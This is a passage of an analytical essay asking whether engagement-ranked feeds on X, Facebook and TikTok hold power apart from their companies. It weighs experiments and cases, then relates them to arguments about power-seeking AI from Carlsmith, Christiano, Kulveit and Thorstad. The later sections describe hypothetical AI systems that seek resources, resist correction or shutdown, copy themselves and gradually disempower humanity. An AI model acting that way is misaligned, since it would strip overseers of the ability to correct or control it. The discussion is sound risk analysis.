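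Longer experiments have not found larger effects. Hostility changed by about 2 degrees in the ten-day study and 1.5 degrees in the six-month study, and did not detectably change in the three-month Facebook experiments. Differences in length therefore explain less of the variation in results than differences in content do. These results are weak evidence about the effects of ten years of use, which no experiment has covered.

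### How strong the case is for each claim

The claim that feeds can shift some opinions has moderate support. The X experiment was large and independent of the company, and its effects on several questions were in the same direction. But it covered only one platform during one summer, and the effect appeared only among people who had previously chosen a chronological feed. The evidence from closed Facebook accounts fits the claim but concerns the whole platform, not the feed alone. The null results from Facebook are evidence against the claim that every ranked feed shifts its long-standing users' opinions at a noticeable rate.

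There is fairly good evidence that seeing more hostile posts in a feed makes people somewhat colder toward the other party, at least for a short time. The evidence that ordinary engagement ranking has this effect, compared with a chronological feed, is weak. The Twitter audit found it in people's immediate reactions to individual tweets, but the experiments that switched people's whole feeds on X, Facebook and Instagram found no change in affective polarization.

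The claim that feeds caused national polarization has the least support. Stray and colleagues put the rise in American affective polarization at about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, and Facebook opened to the general public only about halfway through that period. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that affective polarization fell in six of twelve rich democracies over four decades. People in all twelve took up social media, so that cannot by itself explain why the countries moved in opposite directions, although feeds could have made polarization worse where parties or news media were already driving people apart.

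The 1.5-degree effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge equals about 6 percent of the rise in American polarization. This is not an estimate of the feeds' share of that rise, because the experiment did not change the feeds on people's phones, compared the platforms' rankings with ones designed to be calming, and did not capture the feeds' indirect effects through politicians, journalists and friends. A large national effect would have to come from those indirect effects, which no experiment has yet measured.

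## Whether the power belongs to the system or to the company

Ranked feeds influence what people click on, how long they stay, and perhaps some of their opinions. The fourth premise of the argument is that optimization, and not only company decisions, produced this influence. The fifth is that this influence is power that belongs to the ranking system. Companies own the systems and can rewrite them, which counts against the fifth premise, but researchers have found some effects that nobody is known to have chosen.

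### Four tests

The accounts of power discussed earlier suggest several ways to decide who holds a given power. One is to ask who can redirect the influence, since power in Carlsmith's sense is useful for many ends. Another is to ask who benefits, because Lukes connected power with people's interests, which can include the holder's own. Dahl's later definition refers to preferences, which suggests asking whose aims the influence follows. The sociologist Dennis Wrong defined power as the capacity of some people to produce intended and foreseen effects on others, so it also matters who could foresee the effects.

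The tests can give different answers. Suppose a woman leaves money to a scholarship trust in her will. The trustees can redirect the money, students benefit from it, its use follows her aims, and a local head teacher may be the best at predicting who will apply. Most people would say that the trustees hold the power. The ability to redirect therefore deserves the most weight, although trustees who never looked at the accounts would hold the power in a rather empty sense.

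For a large commercial feed, the tests come out roughly as follows:

| Test | Ranking system | Company | Owner | Company and system together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can redirect the influence | No | Yes, within limits | Yes, if the owner controls the company | Yes, through the managers |
| Benefits from it | Not in any clear sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has aims that its direction follows | Only if a training target counts as an aim | For broad goals such as engagement | In a few reported cases | For broad goals, with many unplanned effects |
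| Could foresee the effects | No | Often, once staff had studied them | Only if staff reported them | As well as the company could |

### Elon Musk's posts

The clearest reported case of redirection came in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) recount reports that Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts after his tweet about the Super Bowl did worse than a similar one by President Joe Biden. Musk seemed to confirm the story by posting a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter". The newsletter Platformer, which broke the story, reported that the new code multiplied the scores of his posts by 1,000. That would raise a post's score from 0.001 to 1, which is higher than the 0.695 that the better of the two earlier example posts scored under the 2023 weights.

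If the reports are right, the ranking system's default and the owner's wishes conflicted, and the owner got his way within days.

The evidence for a second boost is much weaker. On 13 July 2024, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic compared how engagement changed after that date for Musk's account and for other prominent political accounts. The last column of the table shows how much higher Musk's figures were than they would have been if they had grown at the same rate as the others'.

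| Measure | Musk's account | Other accounts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 2.38 / 1.57 = 1.52, or 52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 3.38 / 2.52 = 1.34, or 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 2.86 / 2.30 = 1.24, or 24% |

According to Iyer (2024) in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, the researchers first used a statistical technique that detects when a series breaks away from its past average, which identified the date of the endorsement. They then compared the change in Musk's figures with the change in the other accounts' figures. This removes anything that affected all the accounts alike, such as a general rise in interest in politics after the shooting.

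It cannot remove causes specific to Musk. His endorsement of Trump made him part of the biggest news story in the country and gave Trump's supporters a new reason to read and share his posts. An unchanged ranking system would then have predicted more engagement with those posts and shown them to more people. The jump could therefore have come from a deliberate boost, public interest, or public interest that the ranking multiplied. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the paper, told Iyer's outlet that the data could not easily distinguish an intentional change from a quirk of the algorithm.

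The blog post *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, which takes its title from the paper, gives further reasons for caution. The paper had not been peer reviewed, used just ten accounts and did not mention the assassination attempt. It compared Democratic politicians with Republican commentators and Donald Trump Jr. The Republican accounts gained more views after the endorsement, but Iyer reports no partisan difference in retweets. X's public code could not settle the matter either, because the company had not updated it for more than a year.

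### Political posts on Meta's platforms

Meta has reduced the amount of political content it shows users and then reversed course. In February 2021, Facebook began testing a feed with fewer political posts. In February 2024, Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow, unless the user asked for them. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Mark Zuckerberg announced that all three apps would bring such posts back and said users wanted to see them again.

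Meta openly announced changes in both directions, which is good evidence that it can redirect its feeds but poor evidence of its motives. The same blog post, written before the restoration, suggested that Meta avoided political posts partly because they are hard to moderate and partly to please the incoming administration. Critics later explained the restoration as an attempt to please the same administration. If both explanations seem plausible, it is hard to infer a company's motive from the direction of a change.

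By Zuckerberg's own explanation, users' responses had some influence on the decision. But the ranking system did not decide whether demand for political posts should outweigh the trouble they cause.

### Who controls TikTok's American feed

Control of a feed can also be split among several organizations. A 2024 US law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or see the app banned, because Congress feared that China's government could use the feed to influence Americans. In January 2026, ByteDance and a group of investors set up a joint venture. Silver Lake, one of the investors, says in its press release *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* that the venture will retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. The venture also decides which content to remove. Oracle, a software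 company, keeps the algorithm in its cloud and helps review the code. Oracle, Silver Lake and the investment firm MGX each own 15 percent of the venture, and ByteDance owns 19.9 percent.

ByteDance still owns the intellectual property in TikTok's algorithm, according to a staff memo described in Yicai's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*. The US joint venture uses the algorithm under a licence whose terms are undisclosed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* that those terms might stop the venture from removing content controls that the Chinese government requires, and that an existing slant might survive retraining. Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it alone or prevent updates that originate with ByteDance, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*.

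The US senator Edward Markey (2026) raised many of these uncertainties in a letter to the venture in May. He asked whether retraining would cover the whole recommendation system and whether ByteDance would keep any oversight of the code. He also cited a Justice Department official's statement that TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take three years to review. The official doubted that any review could show that the software would be used only for benign commercial purposes, because a subtle adjustment made for propaganda may look like an ordinary one.

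The separation remained incomplete in October 2026. MeNow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) relays a Politico investigation that found American staff still worked regularly with ByteDance's international teams on new features and moderation. The article stresses that the investigation offered no proof that Chinese authorities control the recommendations. CBS News' *DOJ says it's no longer illegal to download TikTok on federal devices* reports that the Justice Department has nonetheless determined that a federal ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applies.

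The redirection test therefore has no single answer for TikTok. The venture has formal authority over the American feed, while ByteDance supplies the underlying software and probably understands it best. Yet the parties disagree only about which organization could redirect the feed, and none of them suggests that the ranking model itself could.

### What European law has compelled

Governments can also redirect feeds by giving orders to the companies that run them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. The platforms must also assess the risks their recommenders create and take steps to reduce those risks.

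In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw its TikTok Lite rewards programme, which gave users points for watching and liking videos, from the EU. In October 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won a case against Meta in Amsterdam. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but sent users back to the ranked feed when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to respect the user's choice.

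Other action has done less to change rankings. The European Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, but that decision concerned its blue check marks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalized recommendations, broke the law, but a preliminary finding does not by itself require TikTok to change anything.

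So far, these measures have mainly given users an alternative to the default feed and removed a feature, without dictating what the default feed should favour. The alternative may do little for long-standing users if the accounts they followed under the ranked feed keep shaping what they see, as the feed-switching experiment on X suggests. The law still treats the company as the party able to obey, since no court could usefully order a click predictor to change its target.

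### Who benefits

A feed's influence brings its company revenue, and the owner benefits from the company's success. An owner can also gain in other ways, as Musk would have if a boost spread his political views. Users also benefit when ranking shows them something they are glad to have seen.

At TikTok, the benefits and the formal control have partly separated. The joint venture is responsible for the American algorithm, but TikTok's global business keeps the advertising and e-commerce. Fortune (2026) expects the arrangement to continue producing meaningful revenue for ByteDance.

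A version of a ranking system that raises engagement survives its A/B test, and the revenue it brings in pays for more computing power and a larger successor. This doesn't show that the system itself benefits, because its survival gives no reason to think that it has interests. Biologists can similarly call a gene successful when it makes many copies of itself without supposing that anything is good or bad for the gene. It also isn't clear what would have survived, since engineers often replace a successful model with one of a different design.

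Benefit is the weakest of the tests when used alone. Umbrella sellers benefit from rain but have no power over it. A company's revenue from a feed counts as evidence of power because the company can also adjust the feed to earn more.

### A political tilt that nobody is known to have chosen

The best case for the system view comes from Twitter before Musk. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used an experiment that Twitter had been running since it introduced personalized ranking in 2016. The company had kept a random 1 percent of users, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed. The researchers compared them with a sample of 4 percent of users who had the ranked feed.

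Their measure of amplification is

amplification = (share of ranked group reached / share of chronological group reached) − 1.

If a party's tweets reach 30 percent of people with the ranked feed and 20 percent of those with the chronological one, the amplification is 0.30 / 0.20 − 1 = 0.5, or 50 percent.

Huszár and colleagues studied tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of them, Twitter's ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The difference was greatest in Canada, where the ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent. In Britain, the figures were 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. In Germany, there was no statistically significant difference.

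Individual politicians' amplification varied widely within each party and was not significantly associated with party. This is compatible with the party-level finding because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians, who each reach 10 users on the chronological feed, with no overlap, and 20 on the ranked feed. Every politician's amplification is then 100 percent. If the left-wing pair share 10 of their users on the ranked feed, they reach 30 different people, up from 20, so their party's amplification is 50 percent. If the right-wing pair share none, they reach 40, so their party's amplification is 100 percent.

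The study found that where far-left or far-right parties had many legislators, Twitter generally amplified them less than moderate parties, which contradicts the simpler view that its ranking favours extremes. The ranking also did not consistently favour governments or oppositions. For American news, the results depended partly on which of two rating services classified the sources, but under one of them right-leaning outlets had a slight advantage over left-leaning ones.

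Huszár and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that parties may use Twitter in different ways, so a ranker could favour one side without any information about party labels. Republicans in the United States were then accusing Twitter of bias against them, so it would have been surprising if the company had been secretly and deliberately boosting the right. But the study cannot rule out every human choice as a cause, and most of the researchers worked for Twitter, which controlled the data.

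Those data also show how optimization can contribute to such an effect. Huszár and colleagues disclose that Twitter had used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking. Engineers could have kept choosing versions that did well on engagement without checking how those versions treated political parties. The company's aim of holding attention would then have set the ranking's broad direction, but nobody would have intended its political direction.

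The tilt would not have followed the ranker's aims either, even if its training target counts as an aim. That target was engagement, and the tilt was at most a by-product. On the aims test, the Twitter case therefore weakens the claim that companies direct everything their feeds do, but it doesn't show that the software directs it instead.

The tilt also became easier to attribute to the company once its own researchers had published it, because a firm that discovers an unplanned effect and leaves it in place could have chosen to change it. Gauthier and colleagues found a rightward shift in opinions on X in 2023 that raises a similar question, and its cause is also unknown.

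### Harms that staff had foreseen

Companies have often learned about harm from their own employees. NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (2026) describes court testimony by Reagen Maher, who worked on safety and investigations at TikTok from 2021 to 2024. She said she spent months trying to get executives to act on sexual content involving minors that viewers could pay to see. Her findings reached the chief operating officer. TikTok says trial lawyers cherry-picked the material to mislead the public. No jury has yet heard the cases that include it.

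Most of this testimony concerns moderation and payments more than ranking, so it is only indirect evidence about who could foresee a feed's effects. A 2026 verdict in Los Angeles is more direct evidence. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to be addictive to young users, but it judged the design as a whole, of which ranking is one part.

Fixing a known harm can be expensive when the harm and the revenue come from the same use. In 2024, NPR reported on documents that showed TikTok employees trying to maximize teenagers' use while the company publicly supported limits on screen time. According to the documents, one feature meant to limit screen time reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok could announce that feature at little cost, but one that halved teenagers' use would have removed nearly an hour a day in which it could show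 each teenager ads.

Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend a fix for Facebook's 2018 ranking change if it meant a material loss of engagement, which fits the same pattern. Some people see this competitive pressure as evidence for the system view. They argue that if any firm that gives up engagement loses its users to a rival, managers who foresee harm have no real choice, and optimization across the whole market determines what feeds do.

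Large platforms do not seem so tightly constrained. Meta cut political recommendations for years, and Instagram kept a ranking term that slightly reduced time spent. In Hardt and colleagues' model, competition strong enough to leave a firm with no freedom also drives its performative power towards zero, so a firm that can shift the behaviour of a billion people probably has some room to accept a lower profit. Commercial pressure explains why it may not want to redirect its feed, but that does not mean it is unable to.

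The ranker itself could not predict any of this. At most, a long-horizon ranker estimates how much someone will use the app later. It may not distinguish a teenager who stays up every night out of anxiety from one who does so out of delight.

### Good intentions and the optimizer's boundary

The exchange about value change mentioned earlier was between Nora Ammann, who wrote *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, and Micah Carroll, one of the researchers behind the concept of natural preference shifts. Ammann calls a change in someone's values illegitimate if the person could not properly shape it or correct its course. She uses performative power to explain how recommender companies cause such changes. A firm that can steer people has a commercial reason to do so, and those people have no meaningful say in where they are steered.

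Carroll objects that this makes the problem look like the result of conscious choices by profit-seeking firms. He accepts that performative power matters for policy, for preventing misuse and for designing rules that discourage firms from changing people for profit. But he thinks the central problem would remain even if a firm were completely benevolent. Its designers would still have to specify which changes in a person's values are acceptable, and nobody knows how to do that. A system that learned to maximize a slightly wrong objective over many interactions could change people in whatever way best met that objective.

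Suppose a charity runs a video app and wants only what is good for Ines. It trains the app's ranker on how satisfied she says she is each month. Her ratings rise fastest when the ranker gradually lowers her standards until almost any video pleases her, so it learns to do that. The charity didn't want this and makes no money from it. It happens because the ranker is trained to raise her ratings, which go up whether her months get better or she becomes easier to please.

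The example supports the fourth premise, because the charity's decisions alone do not explain which change took place. It does not support the fifth, because the charity can change the measure or switch the ranker off once it notices what has happened, and the ranker has no comparable ability to change the charity's plans. Carroll's argument concerns how unwanted influence arises, not who controls it.

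In her reply, Ammann largely agrees, but says that whether influence counts as incentivized depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimizer. She describes a possibility between today's recommenders and a far more powerful AI system that plans such influence by itself. In this scenario, AI systems become so closely integrated with the economy that the economy as a whole acts as the optimizer, even though no single system contains all of the optimization. People would reach that point by handing over one consequential decision after another.

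The company's tests and targets are part of what does the optimizing, so if the system is defined broadly enough to include them, "system or company?" can be a false choice. Researchers can still find grounds for where to draw the boundary by asking what would happen if they changed one part and kept the rest. If replacing the neural network with a different design left a feed's political tilt intact, but changing the weights removed it, they would have good reason to trace the tilt to the weights. The same test could separate the effect of managers' targets from that of the market.

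### Social machines and companies as agents

In *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (2021), Nello Cristianini, Teresa Scantamburlo and James Ladyman argue that people and software can together make up a single agent. They describe "social machines", systems in which human and material parts interact in a structured way. They argue that under certain conditions such a machine is an autonomous agent that pursues a goal, and that many online platforms fit the description.

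The ESP Game, an online game from 2003, is a simple example of a social machine. Two strangers saw the same picture and each typed words, scoring points when their words matched. A matching word was usually a good description of the picture, so thousands of people playing for fun produced labels that a search engine could use. Players didn't need to know about the larger goal. When Ines chooses what to watch on a video app, she likewise plays a small part in determining what other people see.

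The idea explains how a platform can do something that none of its users intends. It fits less well with the claim that the machine is autonomous, because Ines can change one data point, while a manager can change the target for everyone. If the machine pursues engagement only until managers choose another goal, its autonomy depends on their not intervening.

Philosophers have long debated whether a company can itself be an agent. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's internal decision structure, its rules about who decides what and on which grounds, turns the acts of individuals into acts of the corporation. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an organization is an agent if it has goals, represents the world, and acts on those representations to pursue its goals. They also show that such an organization can reach a conclusion that most of its members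 reject.

Suppose three executives must decide whether to launch a new ranking. Company policy is to launch only if the ranking will increase long-term use and will not harm users.

| Executive | Will it raise use? | Is it harmless? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the executives vote on each condition separately and follow the policy, the company launches the ranking, although two of the three think it should not. List and Pettit argue from cases like this that a group's attitudes are not a simple function of its members' attitudes on the same question. A rule that launches any version with enough extra sessions could have a similar result.

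A company and its ranking system together pass the four tests better than the ranking system does alone. The combination can change its own targets, has revenue to gain, pursues goals and employs people who study its effects. But it also includes executives who know what attention, money and political access are good for, and who plan accordingly. If the combination holds the power, then the holder has awareness, which contradicts the argument's conclusion.

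Knowledge in one part of a company does not always reach the people who make decisions, so the company may act without awareness of particular effects. TikTok's safety staff, for example, may understand a harm that the people deciding on a launch never consider. Twitter may also have been unaware of its political tilt before its researchers measured it. A company is much less likely to be unaware of its power over attention, which Meta's executives explain to investors every quarter as the source of the company's revenue.

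### Control over an unplanned direction

The evidence fits a mixed view better than the claim that the power belongs entirely to the system or entirely to the company. Companies have the power to redirect their feeds, but optimization sets much of the direction by default.

Suppose a feed has 200 effects that somebody might care about, and its managers track five of them, including sessions and the share of political posts. They can change any of those five if they accept the tradeoffs. Optimizing for engagement determines the other 195. Once a journalist reveals a sixth effect, the managers can track it too and decide what to do about it. If it continues after that, their decision is the reason, even though optimization may have produced it.

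On this view, the evidence supports the fourth premise, which is only that company decisions were not the whole cause. A company decided to rank by engagement, and optimization then found which posts engaged people. Twitter's political tilt would presumably not have taken the form it did without both. The tilt can't be split into a percentage from each, just as a rectangle's area can't be split between its width and its height. The fifth premise fails the redirection test, and the results of the other tests do not make up for that.

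Defenders of the company view may think this attributes too much to the software. They can argue that a manager who could have measured the other 195 effects is responsible for choosing not to, just as someone who lets a dog run loose in a park is responsible for the damage it does, even though they didn't choose what it would damage. This is a good argument about blame, and the mixed view can accept it, because a person may be to blame for an effect whose direction they neither chose nor predicted.

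A more serious doubt is how far companies can redirect their feeds. They choose the targets and weights but not the consequences, as Facebook's managers learned after the 2018 change. Perhaps nobody fully understands software as large as TikTok's, and a company cannot correct an effect it cannot detect. If managers changed the target several times to remove a harmful effect and it returned each time, they would have little real power to redirect the feed. Facebook did have some of that power, because Zuckerberg could have extended his staff's proposed fix to more topics.

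## What the case shows about power-seeking AI

If Facebook's managers can undo a harmful ranking change, the harm continues only as long as they tolerate it. Anyone who argues that AI could permanently disempower humanity therefore has to explain why people would fail to correct the problem. Carlsmith's explanation relies on strategic awareness, which today's click predictors very probably lack, so people who see ranking systems as a warning of catastrophe need a different one.

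### What strategic awareness adds

An AI system that aims to raise a company's sales and plans with an accurate model of the world can work out that more money and computing power would help it sell more, and that it will sell nothing once someone switches it off. A system that aims to cure a disease could reach the same conclusions. Strategic awareness thus gives systems with very different objectives a reason to seek power and resist correction.

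In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with a nuclear meltdown. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or outwit the people containing it. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to what he fears because they are good at copying themselves, but he thinks they also lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

His argument also requires power-seeking on an enormous scale. One premise is that AI systems will seek power in ways that cause, for example, more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. The next is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. He allows that someone might restate the argument to rely less on agency, in terms of how AI systems generalize from training to new situations. But he thinks the argument is strongest when it assumes that systems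 will learn to plan.

Carlsmith counts corporations and nations as human agents because people are a central part of them. Under that classification, humans still hold the power a company gains from its feed, however badly the company uses it.

### Influence, power and disempowerment

The case of ranking systems might support any of three conclusions, each of which needs something more than the fact that rankers influence people:

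| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Influence can grow without awareness | Earlier influence helps to cause the later growth |
| Power can grow without awareness | The influence counts as power, and its holder lacks awareness |
| Humanity can lose power without any AI system being strategically aware | The loss covers most of what people now control, and people cannot reverse it |

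The claim about influence is the easiest to accept because nicotine's growing hold on smokers already supports it. Feeds also use a selection process that can keep finding new ways to hold attention, although nobody outside the companies knows how much of the feeds' growth comes from it.

The claim about power is much harder to support, because a ranker cannot redirect its own influence. Dahl's formula alone does not require that ability, but a storm would then have power too, and it would no longer be surprising that a ranker does.

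People can lose power without an AI system, or anything else, gaining it. In a traffic jam, every driver loses the ability to get home on time, but the jam does not become able to pursue goals. A person could therefore agree that companies hold all the power in today's feeds and still worry that people will eventually lose control of their societies.

That worry depends on how widely the loss spreads and whether people can reverse it. Kuaishou's average daily user spent about 14 percent of a 16-hour waking day on its apps, which is a lot of attention, but feeds do not directly run courts, farms or armies. Carlsmith expects power-seeking systems to resist correction. Without such systems, something else would have to stop people from reversing the loss, such as competition between firms or dependence on software that nobody understands.

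### How a ranker differs from a power-seeking system

A ranker's influence serves one narrow score. Money and allies would help almost any planner, but they play no part in a click predictor's estimate of whether a user will watch a clip. A narrow score can still have wide effects, because attention affects what people learn, buy and vote for. European parties complained that Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking formula had altered how they campaigned, although the formula did not mention politics. These wide effects don't make the influence useful to the ranker for other ends.

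A ranker also cannot use its influence for another goal. The leader of a political movement can ask the same followers for votes, donations or a strike, but a model trained to predict clicks can only predict clicks. Advertising revenue partly overcomes this limit, since the company can spend it on data centres, lobbying or a new app. But managers decide how to spend it and understand what it can achieve, so this is a case of people knowingly gaining power with the help of software.

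The most important difference is that a ranker does not defend its influence. If engineers raise the weight on replies, the software sorts by the new weight and does not try to restore the old one. If they delete the model, it does not copy itself elsewhere.

Some of a ranker's influence may still outlast it through people's habits and the accounts they follow, as the phone and X experiments suggest. Revenue can also make managers reluctant to change a harmful ranker.

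This persistence makes correction slower or harder, but it differs from resistance. Habits fade, and users can unfollow accounts. A system that acted to keep its influence would respond to each attempt at correction, perhaps by finding another way to reach the same users.

Selection can produce a similar response without awareness. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the drugs kill the susceptible ones and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a ranker, 20 of which raise engagement by provoking quarrels. Its harm detector catches 18 of the 20, and the company picks the version with the highest engagement from the remaining 82. If quarrels raise engagement more than anything else, the company will pick one of the two harmful versions the detector missed. Better detectors would remove some of these versions but might leave others whose harm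 was even harder to see.

A recommender system can cause irreversible harm without resisting correction. If a feed spreads a false rumour on the eve of an election, correcting the ranking a week later will not change the result. But a single irreversible harm is far from permanent disempowerment, which would require people to also lose the means of correcting later mistakes.

### Gradual disempowerment

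*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers an explanation of why correction might fail "without any coordinated power-seeking". Nora Ammann and David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the research on value change and hidden incentives discussed earlier.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, but governments also depend on citizens for taxes, and employers depend on them for work. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. If AI replaced most of that labour, governments and firms would have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues cite some oil-rich states, which depend less on taxing their citizens, as an example of how this can weaken political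 participation.

Competition would probably make it hard to stop shifting control from people to AI, because firms and states that keep people in charge would lose to those that do not. The resulting problems could also reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to lobby against laws that protect workers.

Kulveit and colleagues mention recommenders mostly as precedents. They list product recommendation among the few economic choices people have already delegated to algorithms. They also say, without citing a study, that A/B testing and recommendation algorithms have made content more addictive, and they expect more capable AI to exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently. They think that if AI systems come to consume much of culture, human creators may cater to those systems somewhat as they now cater to the quirks of social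 media algorithms.

The comparison with creators has some support, since Facebook's 2018 change seems to have affected what political parties and page owners posted. But an advertising-funded feed is a poor example of their central mechanism, because it depends on human viewers with money to spend. If most people lost their wages to AI, advertisers would have less reason to pay for their attention. Feeds would fit the mechanism better if platforms replaced human creators with AI-generated videos, although the feeds would still need human viewers.

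### Risks that accumulate

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who helped build the simulated political feed described earlier, gives more attention to how separate harms might combine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

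Her example is set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

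Recommenders have a small part in this scenario. AI assistants and agents "embedded in recommender systems" keep manipulating people and adapt to their responses. Kasirzadeh says no single AI application poses an immediate existential threat, so the scenario does not imply that feeds alone could cause a catastrophe. The scenario also includes more than systems that lack awareness. The assistants could be strategically aware, the networks of hacked devices have "agentic abilities", and malicious people use AI to design biological weapons.

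She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports the claim that a collapse could spread worldwide, but not that it would be permanent, since economies recovered from much of the disruption. The scenario is a thought experiment that illustrates how harms might combine, without estimating how likely that is.

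### Optimizing what is easy to measure

Part of Christiano's account in *What failure looks like* (2019) fits recommenders well, though he does not mention them or feeds. He points out that someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Similarly, a platform can easily measure whether Ines finishes a video, but not whether she is better off for having watched it.

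Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it makes measurable goals much easier to pursue. For a while, people will notice problems and improve the measures, as platforms have done by adding penalties for posts that users report or mute. Eventually, he thinks, the economy will become too complex for people to repair this way, and "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" will work against large attempts to fix it.

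Optimizers with different goals might instead cancel each other out. TikTok and Instagram compete for users' time, so a gain for one is often a loss for the other. But both companies benefit if people spend more time on feeds overall, and competition between them does little to oppose that shared interest. The history of feeds so far does not show whether that interest would defeat a serious attempt at reform.

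Christiano also describes a more dangerous possibility, in which training produces systems that seek to expand their own influence. Such systems would do well in training because good performance would help them gain influence. A commenter on the post notes that "influence" here refers to growth in power and numbers, not social persuasion. This scenario assumes systems that understand the world well, so click predictors provide little evidence for it.

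### Thorstad's demand for evidence

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that arguments about power-seeking AI often establish much less than they need to. He separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power, and the strongest is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

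Rankers don't support the strongest claim about power-seeking AI, because they don't pursue power. Their training targets are better evidence for a different claim, that developers can reward the wrong thing. Thorstad accepts that a simple instruction such as maximizing video watch time could be badly misspecified, but he doubts that a superintelligent system would need to be given its goals so crudely. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But one answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act after being trained with rewards for results.

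People can also mistake a system's training target for its goal. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the quantity that training rewards, such as time spent on a website, from whatever the trained system optimizes internally, if it optimizes anything. A ranker trained on watch time may therefore have no goal of holding people's attention.

Thorstad also asks whether a proposed threat has an easy fix. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems suggesting that agents tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown leaves them no further options. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning suggests that most agents would go there. So either the threat has a simple solution, or counting agents'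 options reveals little about what they will do.

Kulveit and colleagues can accept most of this, because their argument does not require any AI system to seek power. But they still have to show that the threat will last. Some problems with feeds have been easy to fix, and competition did not stop Meta from cutting political recommendations. They could reply that competitive pressure will grow as AI replaces more human work, but that is a prediction about other systems, and the history of feeds provides little evidence for it.

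### Growth against the operators' decisions

Cars, electricity and television all gained enormous influence over how people live, in large part because people kept buying, building and selling them. Growing influence alone therefore doesn't show that a feed differs from an ordinary successful technology. Stronger evidence of blind accumulation would be a feed whose influence kept growing after the people who ran it had seriously tried to reduce it.

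Suppose that data, habits and creators' responses would increase a feed's influence by 10 percent a month, and the company's corrections then remove 20 percent. Influence falls by 12 percent a month, because 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88. If the corrections remove only 5 percent, influence grows by 4.5 percent a month (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045), but this might mean only that the company hasn't tried very hard. It would be more worrying if the company went back to removing 20 percent, but the increase before corrections rose to 30 percent, perhaps because creators had found new ways to provoke people. Influence would then still grow by 4 percent a month (1.30 × 0.80 = 1.04).

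Researchers would also have to rule out other causes, such as a new group of users coming online. A company could help by making the corrections only in randomly chosen regions, then tracking influence in all regions for a year. If influence fell in the corrected regions, the company would still be in control. If it levelled off, habits or followed accounts might explain why. The result would fit blind accumulation only if influence kept growing through the feed's own feedback after repeated, well-funded corrections.

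None of the cases described so far meets this standard. Musk and Meta's managers apparently got the ranking changes they ordered. The finding that opinions persisted after X's ranking was switched off comes closer, but the researchers did not find that the effect kept growing, and X had not tried to reverse it.

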